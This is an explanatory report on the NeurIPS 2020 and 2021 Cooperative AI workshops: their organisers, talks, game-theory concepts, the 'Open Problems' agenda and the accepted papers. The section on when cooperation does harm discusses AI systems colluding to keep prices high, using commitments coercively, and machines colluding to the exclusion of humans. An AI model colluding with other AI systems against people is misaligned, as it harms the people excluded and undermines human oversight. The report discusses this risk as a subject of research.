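# The Cooperative AI Workshops at NeurIPS 2020 and 2021

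## What were the Cooperative AI workshops, and who organised them?

The Cooperative AI workshops were one-day online meetings held on 12 December 2020 and 14 December 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main annual machine learning conferences. They covered cooperative AI, which is AI research that aims to help people, machines and organisations find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Workshop: Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020) gave examples of cooperation problems ranging from highway driving to disarmament and climate change.

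NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) has a main programme of invited talks and refereed papers, followed by less formal workshops. Each workshop has its own organisers, who choose a theme, invite speakers and issue a separate call for papers. Getting a workshop accepted at NeurIPS is a much smaller undertaking than founding a conference. *What's happening at NeurIPS this week* (2020), a guide from the AI research news site AIhub, listed Cooperative AI as one of many workshops that year.

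Researchers could submit papers of up to eight pages. Review was double-blind, so reviewers and authors did not know each other's identities. The 2020 workshop had 49 reviewers, including six of its organisers, and some reviewers had papers in the programme. Accepted papers were non-archival, meaning they did not count as formal publications and could still be submitted to a journal or conference. This suits early work but makes acceptance weaker evidence of a paper's quality than acceptance at the main conference. For 2021 the organisers also barred papers already accepted by NeurIPS or one of five other large AI conferences (Cooperative AI workshop, 2021).

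### Agents, games and equilibria

Most of the talks and papers assume familiarity with a few terms from machine learning and game theory. An *agent* is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. It may be a program, a robot or a person, and in economic models it is often a firm or a state. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* trains several agents this way in an environment where each one's results depend on what the others do. This is harder than training one agent, because the best behaviour for each keeps changing as the others learn. Agents that have trained together may also settle on habits that newcomers don't share, a problem that speakers discussed in both years.

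A *game*, in the technical sense, has players, a set of strategies for each player and a payoff for every combination of strategies. An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example. Barfuss (2022) used the following payoffs in *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, with Agent 1's payoff first in each cell.

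| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Agent 2 cooperates, Agent 1 gets 3 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. If Agent 2 defects, Agent 1 gets 0 by defecting and −2 by cooperating. So Agent 1 does better by defecting whatever Agent 2 does, and the same is true for Agent 2. The only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 0, although both would get 1 if they cooperated.

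If the two play repeatedly, each can answer a defection with a later one, so cooperation can be stable. Changing the rules can also make cooperation the better choice. If an authority fines every defector more than 2 points, a defector ends up with less than 1 against a cooperator and less than −2 against another defector, so cooperating is better in both cases. Choosing rules so that self-interested players reach a good outcome is called *mechanism design*. Auctions and voting systems are familiar examples.

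Other games have more than one equilibrium, and the difficulty is settling on one. For example, it hardly matters which side of the road a country drives on, as long as all its drivers choose the same side.

None of these ideas was new in 2020. In *Deep Learning for Solving Large Scale Complex Games* (2022), the computer scientist Bo An, who spoke at the second workshop, traced AI research on cooperative multi-agent systems to the 1980s and research on competitive ones to about 1995.

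### The 2020 workshop

Nine people organised the first workshop, and two of them, Thore Graepel and Allan Dafoe, led it. Graepel was a machine learning researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Dafoe a political scientist at the University of Oxford. Yoram Bachrach also worked at DeepMind, as did Kate Larson, who was a professor at the University of Waterloo too. Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University and Vincent Conitzer were academic computer scientists with long records in multi-agent systems. Gillian Hadfield was a professor of law at the University of Toronto. Eric Horvitz came from Microsoft, and the ninth organiser was Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. (Horvitz is missing from the list in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2020), a page on the site of the charity that now keeps the workshops' records, but the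 conference's own programme includes him.)

The workshop had three sponsors. The first was DeepMind, which employed three of the organisers and one of the invited speakers. The second, the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, is a British non-profit that grew out of an EU-funded network of machine learning researchers and had supported NeurIPS and its workshops for ten years. The third, the Partnership on AI, is a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups to work on AI governance. Part of the sponsors' money went towards registration fees for participants from underrepresented groups.

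The day ran from 8.20 am to just before 4 pm, US Eastern time. Speakers recorded their talks beforehand, and participants could watch them in advance. Only the question sessions, posters and closing remarks were live, according to the schedule of the Cooperative AI workshop. After a welcome from Bachrach and Hadfield, Graepel and Dafoe spent half an hour on open problems in the field. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a long paper on the same subject, came out three days later. Five half-hour invited talks followed the session on open problems. Participants then sent in written questions, which Natasha Jaques of Google put to the speakers, with 15 minutes for each speaker.

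Three of the invited speakers worked on AI. One of them, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, spoke about *ad hoc teamwork*, which means working with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. Stone argued that robots and software agents will increasingly have to work this way. Their designers cannot write a team strategy in advance, so each agent has to be ready for many types of teammate.

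Kraus described a more commercial kind of cooperation, in which a few human operators serve many users. The operators supervise patients' treatment at home, steer autonomous vehicles remotely when the vehicles need help, or advise a bank's customers online. A software agent watches an operator and recommends what to do next. Kraus wanted to use fewer operators and make users more satisfied, and also listed the operators' satisfaction as a goal. However, Kraus said the agents could learn from the operators and eventually replace them in many of their tasks, so it is questionable whether the operators would benefit.

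The third of these talks, on fairness, was William Isaac's *Can Cooperation make AI (and Society) Fairer?* (Isaac, 2020), which has a recording but no abstract. Isaac was on DeepMind's ethics and society team and had earlier studied bias in the machine learning systems that American criminal justice agencies use.

The two remaining speakers were social scientists. Hadfield talked about the role of enforced rules in human cooperation. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, talked about the difference between playing a given game well and designing a better one.

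An hour-long poster session followed in GatherTown, an online space where participants could walk up to authors and talk to them. Larson then moderated a panel on the main open questions in cooperative AI, with Jaques, Jeffrey Rosenschein of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Authors presented the four prize-winning papers in short talks, and Horvitz closed the day.

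### The 2021 workshop

A new committee of five organised the second workshop. The call for papers, the Cooperative AI workshop's *NeurIPS 2021 Workshop* (2021), lists Edward Hughes of DeepMind; Natasha Jaques of Google Brain and the University of California, Berkeley; Jakob Foerster of Oxford; and Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown of Facebook AI Research. None of the nine organisers from 2020 was on the new committee. Dafoe, by then at DeepMind, returned as a panellist. Graepel was on the programme only as a co-author of one accepted paper.

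At least four of the five newcomers had contributed to the first workshop. Jaques had moderated its question sessions and sat on its panel, Hughes and Bullard had reviewed papers for it, and Brown had co-written one of the papers it accepted. Foerster had no visible part in the 2020 programme. The change looks like a handover from senior figures to younger researchers who were already connected to the project, although no one involved seems to have published an account of how it happened.

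DeepMind sponsored the workshop again, along with the Cooperative AI Foundation, founded between the two meetings, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society at the University of Toronto. Dafoe, who was on the programme, was a trustee of the foundation, and Hadfield, who gave the closing remarks, directed the institute. Help with registration fees was again available.

The committee also started a mentorship scheme. Junior researchers who planned to submit a paper and had spent less than three years on a doctorate could ask for a senior researcher with relevant expertise as a mentor. The mentor would give one to two hours of feedback on the method and the draft, by email and in a call. If there were too few mentors, applicants from underrepresented groups would have priority. When Bullard sent out the call for papers on the committee's behalf, more people had signed up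 to receive advice than to give it.

The programme was over an hour longer than the previous year's, with six invited talks and two poster sessions instead of one. Hughes and Brown moderated the live questions. Bullard chaired the panel, which was live this time and lasted an hour. The panellists were Dafoe, the computer scientists Fei Fang of Carnegie Mellon University and Christopher Amato of Northeastern University, and Elizabeth Adams, a specialist in AI ethics at Stanford.

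According to the description in NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI*, the committee divided the theme into two questions. The first was how to give AI systems a reason to cooperate, and the second was how to get agents to coordinate when they already have a reason to cooperate. Its example of the second was *zero-shot coordination*, in which agents must coordinate at test time with partners they had not trained with.

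Two of the talks were about coordination. An, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, spoke on learning to coordinate in complex environments, and had led the team that won Microsoft's Collaborative AI Challenge in 2017. Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford, gave a talk called *The Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Interaction*, about the norms that partners develop through repeated interaction. Sadigh began with conventions in language and moved on to conventions in action, then proposed that an agent separately learn what follows from the rules of the task and what is specific to one partner. When the partner changes, such an agent could in principle keep what it knows about the task and relearn only the partner's habits. Sadigh ended by discussing roads shared by human drivers and autonomous cars, where a traffic planner might use the conventions that emerge to route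 vehicles better.

Nika Haghtalab, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke about incentives in *Collaborative Machine Learning*, the only live invited talk. Haghtalab started from the fact that the data and computing power for a large model are seldom in one place. Federated learning lets many parties train a model together while each keeps its own data, but it works only if enough of them join and stay. Haghtalab therefore asked how to design a scheme that benefits participants who want different things from the model, and how to divide the burden of collecting data fairly among them.

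*Estimating Policy Functions in Payment Systems using Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Pablo Samuel Castro, a researcher at Google Brain, and economists at the Bank of Canada. Large banks settle their debts to one another through a high-value payments system, and every morning each bank decides how much money to put into it. Putting in money is costly, and the right amount depends on what the other banks do, so there is no formula for the best choice except in simple cases. The researchers had reinforcement learning agents play the banks. In a simplified game with two agents, both learned the policy that minimised the cost of processing their payments. In more complex versions, the agents learned to reduce their costs, which is a weaker result. Each agent considered only its own costs, so the experiment shows how self-interested players respond to one another more than how they might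 cooperate. Castro (2022), in *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explained at another workshop that the practical aim was to help regulators keep such systems safe and efficient.

In *Democracy and the Pursuit of Randomness*, Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard University, discussed citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot to deliberate on a public question. Procaccia described two conflicting demands, that the assembly mirror the population and that every person have a fair chance of a seat. If few young people volunteer, for instance, an assembly with the right share of young members gives each young volunteer better odds than each older one. Procaccia's group had designed lotteries that balance the two demands and released them as free software, which organisers of real assemblies had adopted.

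Michael Muthukrishna, an economic psychologist at the London School of Economics, was the only invited speaker from outside computer science. In *Cultural Evolution and Human Cooperation*, he began with how odd it is that people live peacefully among strangers. Chimpanzees do not, and a few centuries ago strangers were a potential threat to people too. Societies still differ in how much they cooperate and on what. Muthukrishna also warned those hoping to replicate human cooperation that the evolutionary mechanisms that explain it undermine one another and can also lock in uncooperative or harmful behaviour.

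### The range of disciplines

Both committees wanted an interdisciplinary meeting. In 2020 the organisers promised speakers from AI and machine learning, political science, economics and law, and they largely kept that promise. Two of the five invited talks were by social scientists, Fearon and Hadfield. In 2021 a social scientist gave one of the six, although the committee had added cognitive science, fairness and human-AI interaction to its list of relevant fields. The call for papers had also announced Michael Tomasello, a psychologist known for studies of cooperation in children and apes, but he was not on the final programme.

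The panels, by contrast, drew on more fields in 2021. All four panelists in 2020, including Larson, were computer scientists, whereas Dafoe and Adams brought political science and ethics to the 2021 panel. The computer scientists who spoke in 2021 also covered a wide range of subjects, from central banking to democratic lotteries. Still, the invited talks in 2020 included much more about institutions and politics from specialists in those subjects than the invited talks in 2021 did.

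## What did the organisers mean by cooperative AI?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* is the fullest account of what the organisers meant by the term, and Graepel and Dafoe's opening talk in 2020 had the same title. Dafoe and colleagues wrote the paper's first draft in August 2019, sixteen months before the 2020 workshop. Some of them later condensed the idea into a short statement of aims, which they sent to potential co-organisers from 4 June 2020 and published on 1 September.

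Four of the paper's eight authors helped to organise the first workshop, and Hughes helped to organise the second. All eight except Dafoe worked at DeepMind. They said that they wrote as enthusiasts for deep learning and reinforcement learning, and that people who build social platforms would see the subject differently.

### A bet about conversations

The organisers wanted "cooperative AI" to have a precise meaning because it might otherwise be confused with vaguer terms such as "trustworthy AI" and "beneficial AI". The research they had in mind was still very broad, including self-driving cars, translation software, auctions and voting rules. They hoped it would eventually help countries prepare for pandemics.

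They defended this breadth by arguing that a research field is a bet about which conversations will be productive, and not only a set of topics. Dafoe and colleagues thought that AI researchers and the biologists, economists and political scientists who study cooperation were missing some of these conversations. They blamed the lack of a shared goal and vocabulary, and of any deliberate effort to bring the groups together. They proposed no way in the paper to judge whether the bet had succeeded.

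The authors credited Kraus, one of the workshop's organisers, with arguing in 1997 for an interdisciplinary approach to problems in which interests partly conflict. Since then, machine learning had advanced a great deal, and companies were starting to deploy AI systems throughout society. Conventions and institutions are hard to change once people rely on them, so the authors wanted research on cooperation to come early.

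### Common interest and conflict

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" places interactions on a range from pure common interest, where whatever is better for one agent is better for all, to pure conflict, where whatever is better for one is worse for the other, as in chess. Interactions between these extremes involve mixed motives. Cooperation is possible in every case except pure conflict.

Dafoe and colleagues argued that pure conflict is rare. With three or more players it hardly ever occurs, because two of them can usually gain by combining against a third. To show that it is also rare between two players, they used a chart of all the games in which each player has two strategies. Each player can rank the four outcomes of such a game in 24 ways, so there are 576 pairs of rankings. Many of these are the same game with the strategies relabelled, and removing the duplicates leaves 144 games.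 The overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Only 6 are pure conflict, if that means one player's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's.

But this is a count of possible games and doesn't show how often people or machines play each one. The authors said only that they believed pure conflict was relatively rare in the real world too.

Even so, the most famous successes of multi-agent AI were in the zero-sum games of chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. The authors suggested that researchers had favoured these games because they are easier to solve. In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategies with the best guaranteed results also form an equilibrium, and a computer can find them efficiently. The work was useful beyond such games, since a method developed for poker later improved algorithms for games with mixed motives.

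The paper used citation counts to check whether the imbalance went beyond the famous cases. When machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cited multi-agent work, about 10 to 15% of the citations went to work on conflict games, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. The cited papers were sorted using keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional", which the paper called a rough proxy. Misclassification probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But at least 85% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning went to other work, so the count shows only a tilt towards conflict games.

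### Four capabilities and four games

Most of the paper is about the capabilities agents need to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues grouped these under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrated them with the games below. The players are called Row and Column, and Row's payoff is listed first.

| Game | Actions (A / B) | Both A | Row A, Column B | Row B, Column A | Both B |
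|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | C / D | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | stag / hare | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | swerve / straight | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate / defect | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

**Understanding.** In the assurance game, two researchers each choose between working on problem C and problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem as long as Column works on it too. Both do best if they both choose C, but Row may not know what Column prefers. If Row thinks Column will choose C with probability *p*, Row's expected payoff is 1.1*p* − 0.1 from choosing C and 1 − *p* from choosing D, so Row should choose C only if *p* is above about 0.52. If Row chooses D and Column chooses C, Row gets 0 instead of 1 and Column gets 0.5 instead of 1. If Row knows Column's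 preferences, Row can expect Column to choose C and will choose C too.

The authors pointed out that more understanding does not always help cooperation. Suppose two players both know how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play, know that the other knows, and so on. Both will defect in the last round, because nobody can punish them afterwards. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start.

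**Communication.** In the Stag Hunt, players who know the payoffs can still fail to coordinate, because there are two equilibria. Two hunters who hunt stag together get 1 each, but one who hunts stag alone gets −1.2. Hunting hare always pays 0. Stag is worth the risk only if the chance that the other hunter joins in is above about 0.55, so two cautious hunters may both settle for hare. They can solve this by talking. If Row says "stag" and Column believes it, Column's best reply is stag, which gives Row a reason to do as announced. Row also has nothing to gain by lying, because a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other does.

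**Commitment.** Talk is less useful in Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants to go straight while the other swerves, so each has a reason to announce "straight" and to ignore the other's announcement. But if Row can prove that its car won't turn, Column has to choose between swerving, which gets it 0.5, and crashing, which gets it 0, so it swerves.

That commitment prevents a crash but gives Row 1.5 and Column only 0.5. If Column had committed first, the payoffs would be reversed. The total is 2 either way, so the aim of improving joint welfare does not settle who should get the better deal. The authors called their definition "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given situation and set of agents, which seems too confident here. One paper accepted in 2021 was about such disagreements.

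In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so neither understanding nor communication helps. An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help either, because the other player would defect and get 1.5. A conditional promise does work. If Row is bound to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates, Column gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Such promises are hard to make binding because they commit the promiser to a pattern of behaviour instead of a single act. The paper suggests several ways to do it, including reputation, legal contracts, a trusted third party and software that carries out an agreement automatically. Its real-world example is a compact among American states, in which each state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, provided that enough other states do the same.

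**Institutions.** The paper uses "institutions" to mean conventions, norms and formal rules that help players settle on an equilibrium or that change the game itself. One way to change the prisoner's dilemma is to repeat it indefinitely. Suppose each player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ (the *discount factor*) is between 0 and 1, and answers any defection by defecting for ever. Cooperating in every round is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 1.5 at once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, so δ must be at least 1/3. The paper's own example of a strategy that supports cooperation is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. With these payoffs, it also deters defection when δ is at least 1/3.

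Researchers have since tested such devices on language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives average scores for AI agents in four social dilemmas. Without any device the agents scored 0.072, close to what they would get if everyone defected. Repeated play raised the score to 0.587, a mediator to 0.695 and contracts to 0.801. Reputation helped much less. Agents who could see a partner's recent interactions scored 0.321, and those who could also trace the records of the partner's former partners scored 0.227. These results support the paper's emphasis on commitment and institutions. They also show that agents don't necessarily cooperate more when they know more about one another.

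### Designing the game and enforcing its rules

Two of the invited speakers in 2020 focused on institutions. In *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, Fearon thought it fairly clear how AI could help people reach a good outcome in a given game, but less clear how it could help them design a better game. He asked whether there could be an "AI of constitutional design".

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged this question. They cited Fearon's conjecture that changing the game is the harder and more important problem, and they distinguished the perspective of an individual from that of a planner who wants to improve a whole population's welfare. But their main proposal for designing institutions assumes that people have already agreed on what an institution, such as an auction or a voting rule, should achieve. It then uses machine learning to search for a design that achieves it. A constitution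 is harder, because people disagree about what it should achieve and must cooperate to adopt one at all. Dafoe and colleagues did note that rules designed by a machine might work better but be too complicated to understand, and that people may value elections partly because they are simple.

In *The Normative Infrastructure of Cooperation*, Hadfield argued that preferences, incentives to coordinate and two-party promises alone cannot explain the extent of human cooperation. Groups also need rules that third parties enforce, and their members must help punish those who break them. Hadfield therefore wanted developers to build such enforcement into training environments so that AI agents could learn to take part in it.

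The paper agrees with much of this. It counts norms backed by informal punishment as institutions, and says the other three capabilities often depend on institutions. However, all four of its games have only two players, so no third party can punish anyone. The paper also lists institutions as just one of four capabilities, whereas Hadfield thinks the rest depend on group enforcement. A contract, for example, is worth little without a court or something similar to enforce it.

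### The difference from alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what a person or organisation wants it to do. Dafoe and colleagues called this *vertical coordination*, because there is a clear principal whose wishes take priority over the machine's. If alignment succeeds, the person and the machine have a pure common interest. Cooperative AI is mainly about *horizontal coordination*, where several principals' wishes count, as when two people's AI assistants negotiate. It takes everyone's basic preferences as given and studies bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment. Dafoe and colleagues thought alignment researchers gave these subjects too little attention.

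Researchers were already arguing about how much technical work the horizontal problem requires. Three weeks before the workshop, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that aligning one system with one user would not be enough to keep humanity safe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented that people with aligned systems could use them through existing institutions such as firms, governments, markets and democracies. He agreed that these institutions needed improving, but expected that most of the work would not look like AI research and doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. Critch replied that giving everyone a more capable assistant would not automatically make society healthier and might speed up its destruction. He argued that AI systems also have to fit into society,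 which means being transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once without binding promises, two perfectly aligned assistants, each serving only its own user, would both defect. This supports Critch on one point, but it doesn't show whether existing laws and contracts would be enough to prevent the defection, so Christiano's doubt about the need for new computer science still applies.

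Alignment and cooperative AI also overlap. Learning what people want is a central task in alignment, but the paper also lists it under understanding, one of the capabilities needed for cooperation. In a later talk, *Alignment is social*, Hadfield rejected the idea that alignment means collecting people's preferences and building them into a model. If she is right, the vertical problem of aligning an AI with people includes a horizontal problem of cooperation among those people.

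### When cooperation does harm

Dafoe and colleagues conceded that skill at cooperation can hurt people who are left out. Criminals cooperate through hidden online markets, and bidders collude to rig auctions. Pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high even if the firms that use them never communicate. Cooperative skills can also be used to coerce. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that can make believable promises can make believable threats too. In the game of Chicken, the driver who commits to going straight is in effect threatening the other. It would not be easy to remove the coercion and keep the cooperation, because cooperation often depends on punishment.

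They replied with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. They reasoned that cooperation benefits those who cooperate by definition, so any harm must come from side effects. They also expected gains in cooperative skill to add up, whereas gains in coercive skill would cancel out, just as two chess players who both train end up about evenly matched. They also pointed to evolution and history, in which single cells gave way to larger organisms and tribes to cities and states.

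This argument depends heavily on cooperative skill being "widely shared". The harms the authors described typically arise when one group cooperates well at the expense of another, and nothing guarantees that AI will spread the skill evenly. Coercive skills cancel out only if both sides improve by similar amounts. The authors admitted that this part of the argument is strongest when coercion only transfers wealth. For more destructive threats they relied on deterrence and gave nuclear weapons as an example, but decades without nuclear war are weak evidence when one failure could outweigh them all. The historical argument is also weak, because it shows that larger groups tend to win, not that the people they defeated or absorbed were better off.

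"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" left much of this unresolved and suggested looking for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. For instance, a contract needs the consent of everyone involved, so it is harder to use as a threat than a commitment that one side makes alone.

Machines that cooperate better with one another than with people would be an especially worrying case of uneven skill. Critch rated multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing catastrophe, expecting companies to use it mostly to run fleets of machines. Critch thought the most promising projects were those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since they might prevent destructive conflicts, but that even these could make it easier for machines to "collude at the exclusion of humans". According to the AI Safety Book's *Cooperation*, one way this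 could happen is through competition between groups, which encourages cooperation within each group and so might lead AI systems to favour other AI systems over people. Dafoe and colleagues had suggested strong competition between groups as a possible way to teach agents to cooperate. Collusion later became a more prominent concern. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) lists it with miscoordination and conflict as one of three main ways groups of AI systems can fail.

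Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, was more favourable when reviewing a short version of the argument that Dafoe and colleagues published in *Nature*. Shah thought that cooperative AI could help AI systems avoid conflicts and failed bargains, make them easier to align with people, and help people deal with problems such as nuclear war and climate change. Shah was most positive about the last of these, but was less sure about using multi-agent reinforcement learning, and suggested that it might be better to start with a large language model and use human judgements to train it to cooperate. The foundation's tests of language models suggest that Shah was right about which systems would matter, although they do not compare the two ways of training. Neither Shah nor Critch was a complete outsider, since the paper acknowledges input from both and Shah worked at DeepMind, though the newsletter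 gave Shah's personal views.

### The narrower agenda of 2021

The 2021 committee kept the four capabilities but organised the workshop around incentives and coordination. Its statement of aims, preserved by the Cooperative AI Foundation, gave the capabilities only one sentence. For incentives, the committee wanted algorithms that do well in games where one side's gain need not be the other's loss, and that also encourage others to cooperate. Examples include the prisoner's dilemma, bargaining and preventing disasters in traffic. Coordination requires shared conventions, a common language and a division of labour, even when everyone already wants to cooperate. The Stag Hunt is a simple example.

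The 2021 statement kept Fearon's problem of designing better games as a long-term hope that AI might improve the incentives people face. It omitted two other parts of the 2020 statement: the question of how machines could learn human preferences and respect human norms and ethics, and the call for research into exclusion, collusion and coercion.

The committee described zero-shot coordination as a "stepping stone" towards full cooperative AI. In the usual version of that problem, the partners share a goal and only have to work out how to reach it. Dafoe and colleagues had observed that multi-agent reinforcement learning was already moving towards such games without prompting. They had also asked for more work on mixed motives, because problems of trust and commitment arise only when interests conflict.

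## What did the accepted papers study, and did they match the framing?

Fewer than a third of the papers at either workshop were mainly about mixed motives. The first workshop accepted 26 papers and the second 35, and each gave prizes to four. (The Cooperative AI Foundation's later page on the first workshop lists only 24. It leaves out a paper on human computation and one on delegated game playing, and gives no reason.)

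The organisers published plain lists, so the groups in this table are this report's own. Each paper is in only one group, chosen mostly by its title. Papers on voting, bargaining and fair division count as mixed-motive, which is a generous use of the term. Another reader would probably group several papers differently.

| Main subject | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Common interest | 5 | 16 |
| Mixed motives | 8 | 9 |
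| Learning what a human wants | 5 | 3 |
| Computing equilibria | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **26** | **35** |

Common-interest papers rose from about a fifth of the programme to almost half, a change too large to result from a few doubtful classifications. The rise fits the 2021 committee's choice of coordination as one of its two themes. There was no similar rise for the other theme, incentives. Mixed-motive papers fell from 31% to 26%, but reclassifying two papers would erase that difference. The mixed-motive papers on the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2021 list included work on traffic conflicts, delivery firms that share vehicles, and the regulation of social media platforms.

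### The 2020 prize papers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, studied how agents can divide up work without talking to one another. Their agents make salads and other simple dishes in small grid kitchens modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. Each recipe consists of subtasks, such as chopping a tomato or putting it on a plate. An agent keeps a probability for every way of assigning the current subtasks to the cooks, including assignments in which two cooks share one. After each move it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

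P(assignment | moves) ∝ P(assignment) × P(moves | assignment)

The agent treats a move as more probable under an assignment if the move brings the assigned subtask closer to completion. Suppose it thinks its partner is equally likely to be going for the tomato or the lettuce. The partner then steps towards the tomato, which it would do with probability 0.8 if it were going for the tomato and 0.3 if it were going for the lettuce. The probability of "tomato" rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73, and a second such step raises it to 0.88. The agent then does its own part of the most likely assignment.

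The researchers compared this method, called Bayesian Delegation, with four simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. A run ended after 100 steps if the cooks had not finished. These are the average numbers of steps when all the cooks used the same method.

| Method | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same starting beliefs, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 |
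| Updated beliefs, but all assignments equally likely at first | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Cooks never share a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Each cook ignores the others | 71.1 | 75.9 |

The starting beliefs favour subtasks that the cooks can finish quickly. With two cooks, those beliefs account for most of the advantage. Watching the partner saves only about two more steps, though watching helps more with three cooks.

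Wang and colleagues also called their method, Bayesian Delegation, the best at working with unfamiliar partners, but the evidence is weak. When they paired each method with the others, theirs averaged 48.3 steps and the runner-up 48.8, a gap smaller than the standard error. Bayesian Delegation did help weak partners, though. A cook that ignored others needed 58.9 steps alongside Bayesian Delegation and 71.1 alongside a copy of itself.

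In a separate test, 45 people watched six scenes and judged what each cook was doing. Bayesian Delegation's inferences matched their judgments better than the other methods' did. No person cooked with the agents. The researchers also had to supply the list of subtasks, because the standard learning methods they tried never learned a whole recipe within their computing budget. The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* later published the paper.

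All the cooks share one reward, so they have nothing to bargain over. The agents in the prize paper *Learning Social Learning* have separate rewards. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020), evidently a fuller version of that paper, studied whether a novice can learn from experts who have no reason to teach it. Its agents must visit three identical-looking goal tiles on a grid in a hidden order. An agent earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and 1 for each later tile in the right order, but loses 1.5 for a wrong one. Novices that trained alone learned to touch one tile and stop.

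Adding experts did not help ordinary reinforcement learning. A common form adjusts a program's behaviour in proportion to the reward that follows, so a novice learns nothing from watching an expert do something clever if it earns no reward itself. The researchers therefore also trained the novice to predict what it would see next. An expert's unexpected move makes the prediction wrong, and the novice can learn from that error without any reward. With this training, most of the five runs produced novices that outscored the experts. These novices also did well in unfamiliar mazes with new experts, where programs trained to imitate an expert did badly.

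The novices succeeded by waiting while an expert tried the tiles and incurred the penalties, then following once the order was clear. Ndousse and colleagues described this as a non-cooperative strategy. An expert loses nothing by being watched, so the experiment involves no real conflict. If every agent waited for another to go first, nobody would find the order, which would be a mixed-motive problem. That problem never arose because the experts had already learned the task and did not hold back.

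The other two prize papers dealt with machines that help a person without being given that person's goal. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and nine colleagues, compared two designs. In reward learning, one part of the system estimates what the person wants and another part acts on that estimate. In assistance, a single system does both. It is designed to serve the person's goal, which the person is assumed to know, and it can act to learn more about that goal when doing so is useful.

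Shah explained the difference in a 2022 interview on the TalkRL podcast, using the example of a robot baking a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. If these are equally likely, a robot that must settle on an estimate of her preference before it starts will be right one time in three. An assistance robot can make the crust, which is the same for all three, and ask about the filling when Alice gets home.

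Such a robot also has a reason to ask only about things that affect its plans, whereas a reward learner might ask where Alice would want to hide if Martians landed, since the answer is part of what she wants. And an assistance robot can learn while it helps. If Alice starts collecting ingredients, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

The paper proved that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance in which all the communication comes first. It described what an ideal agent would do, as Shah acknowledged, and left open how to build one. An ideal assistant has to keep track of every goal the person might have, which quickly becomes too much to compute. Researchers have since made progress. Earlier work had used only simple settings, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) took on the problem of scale. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi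 and colleagues, gave the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for repeated interaction between a person and an assistant. Its co-authors include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the prize paper, and Haghtalab, who spoke at the 2021 workshop.

In *Watch-And-Help*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) built a test that separates learning from helping, much as reward learning does. An AI agent called Bob watches Alice, a planning program designed to behave like a person, demonstrate a household task once. Bob then has to help her reach the same goal in a different apartment within 250 steps. The goals are lists such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. The researchers provided 1,011 training tasks and two sets of 100 test tasks, with combinations of items that Bob had not seen in training.

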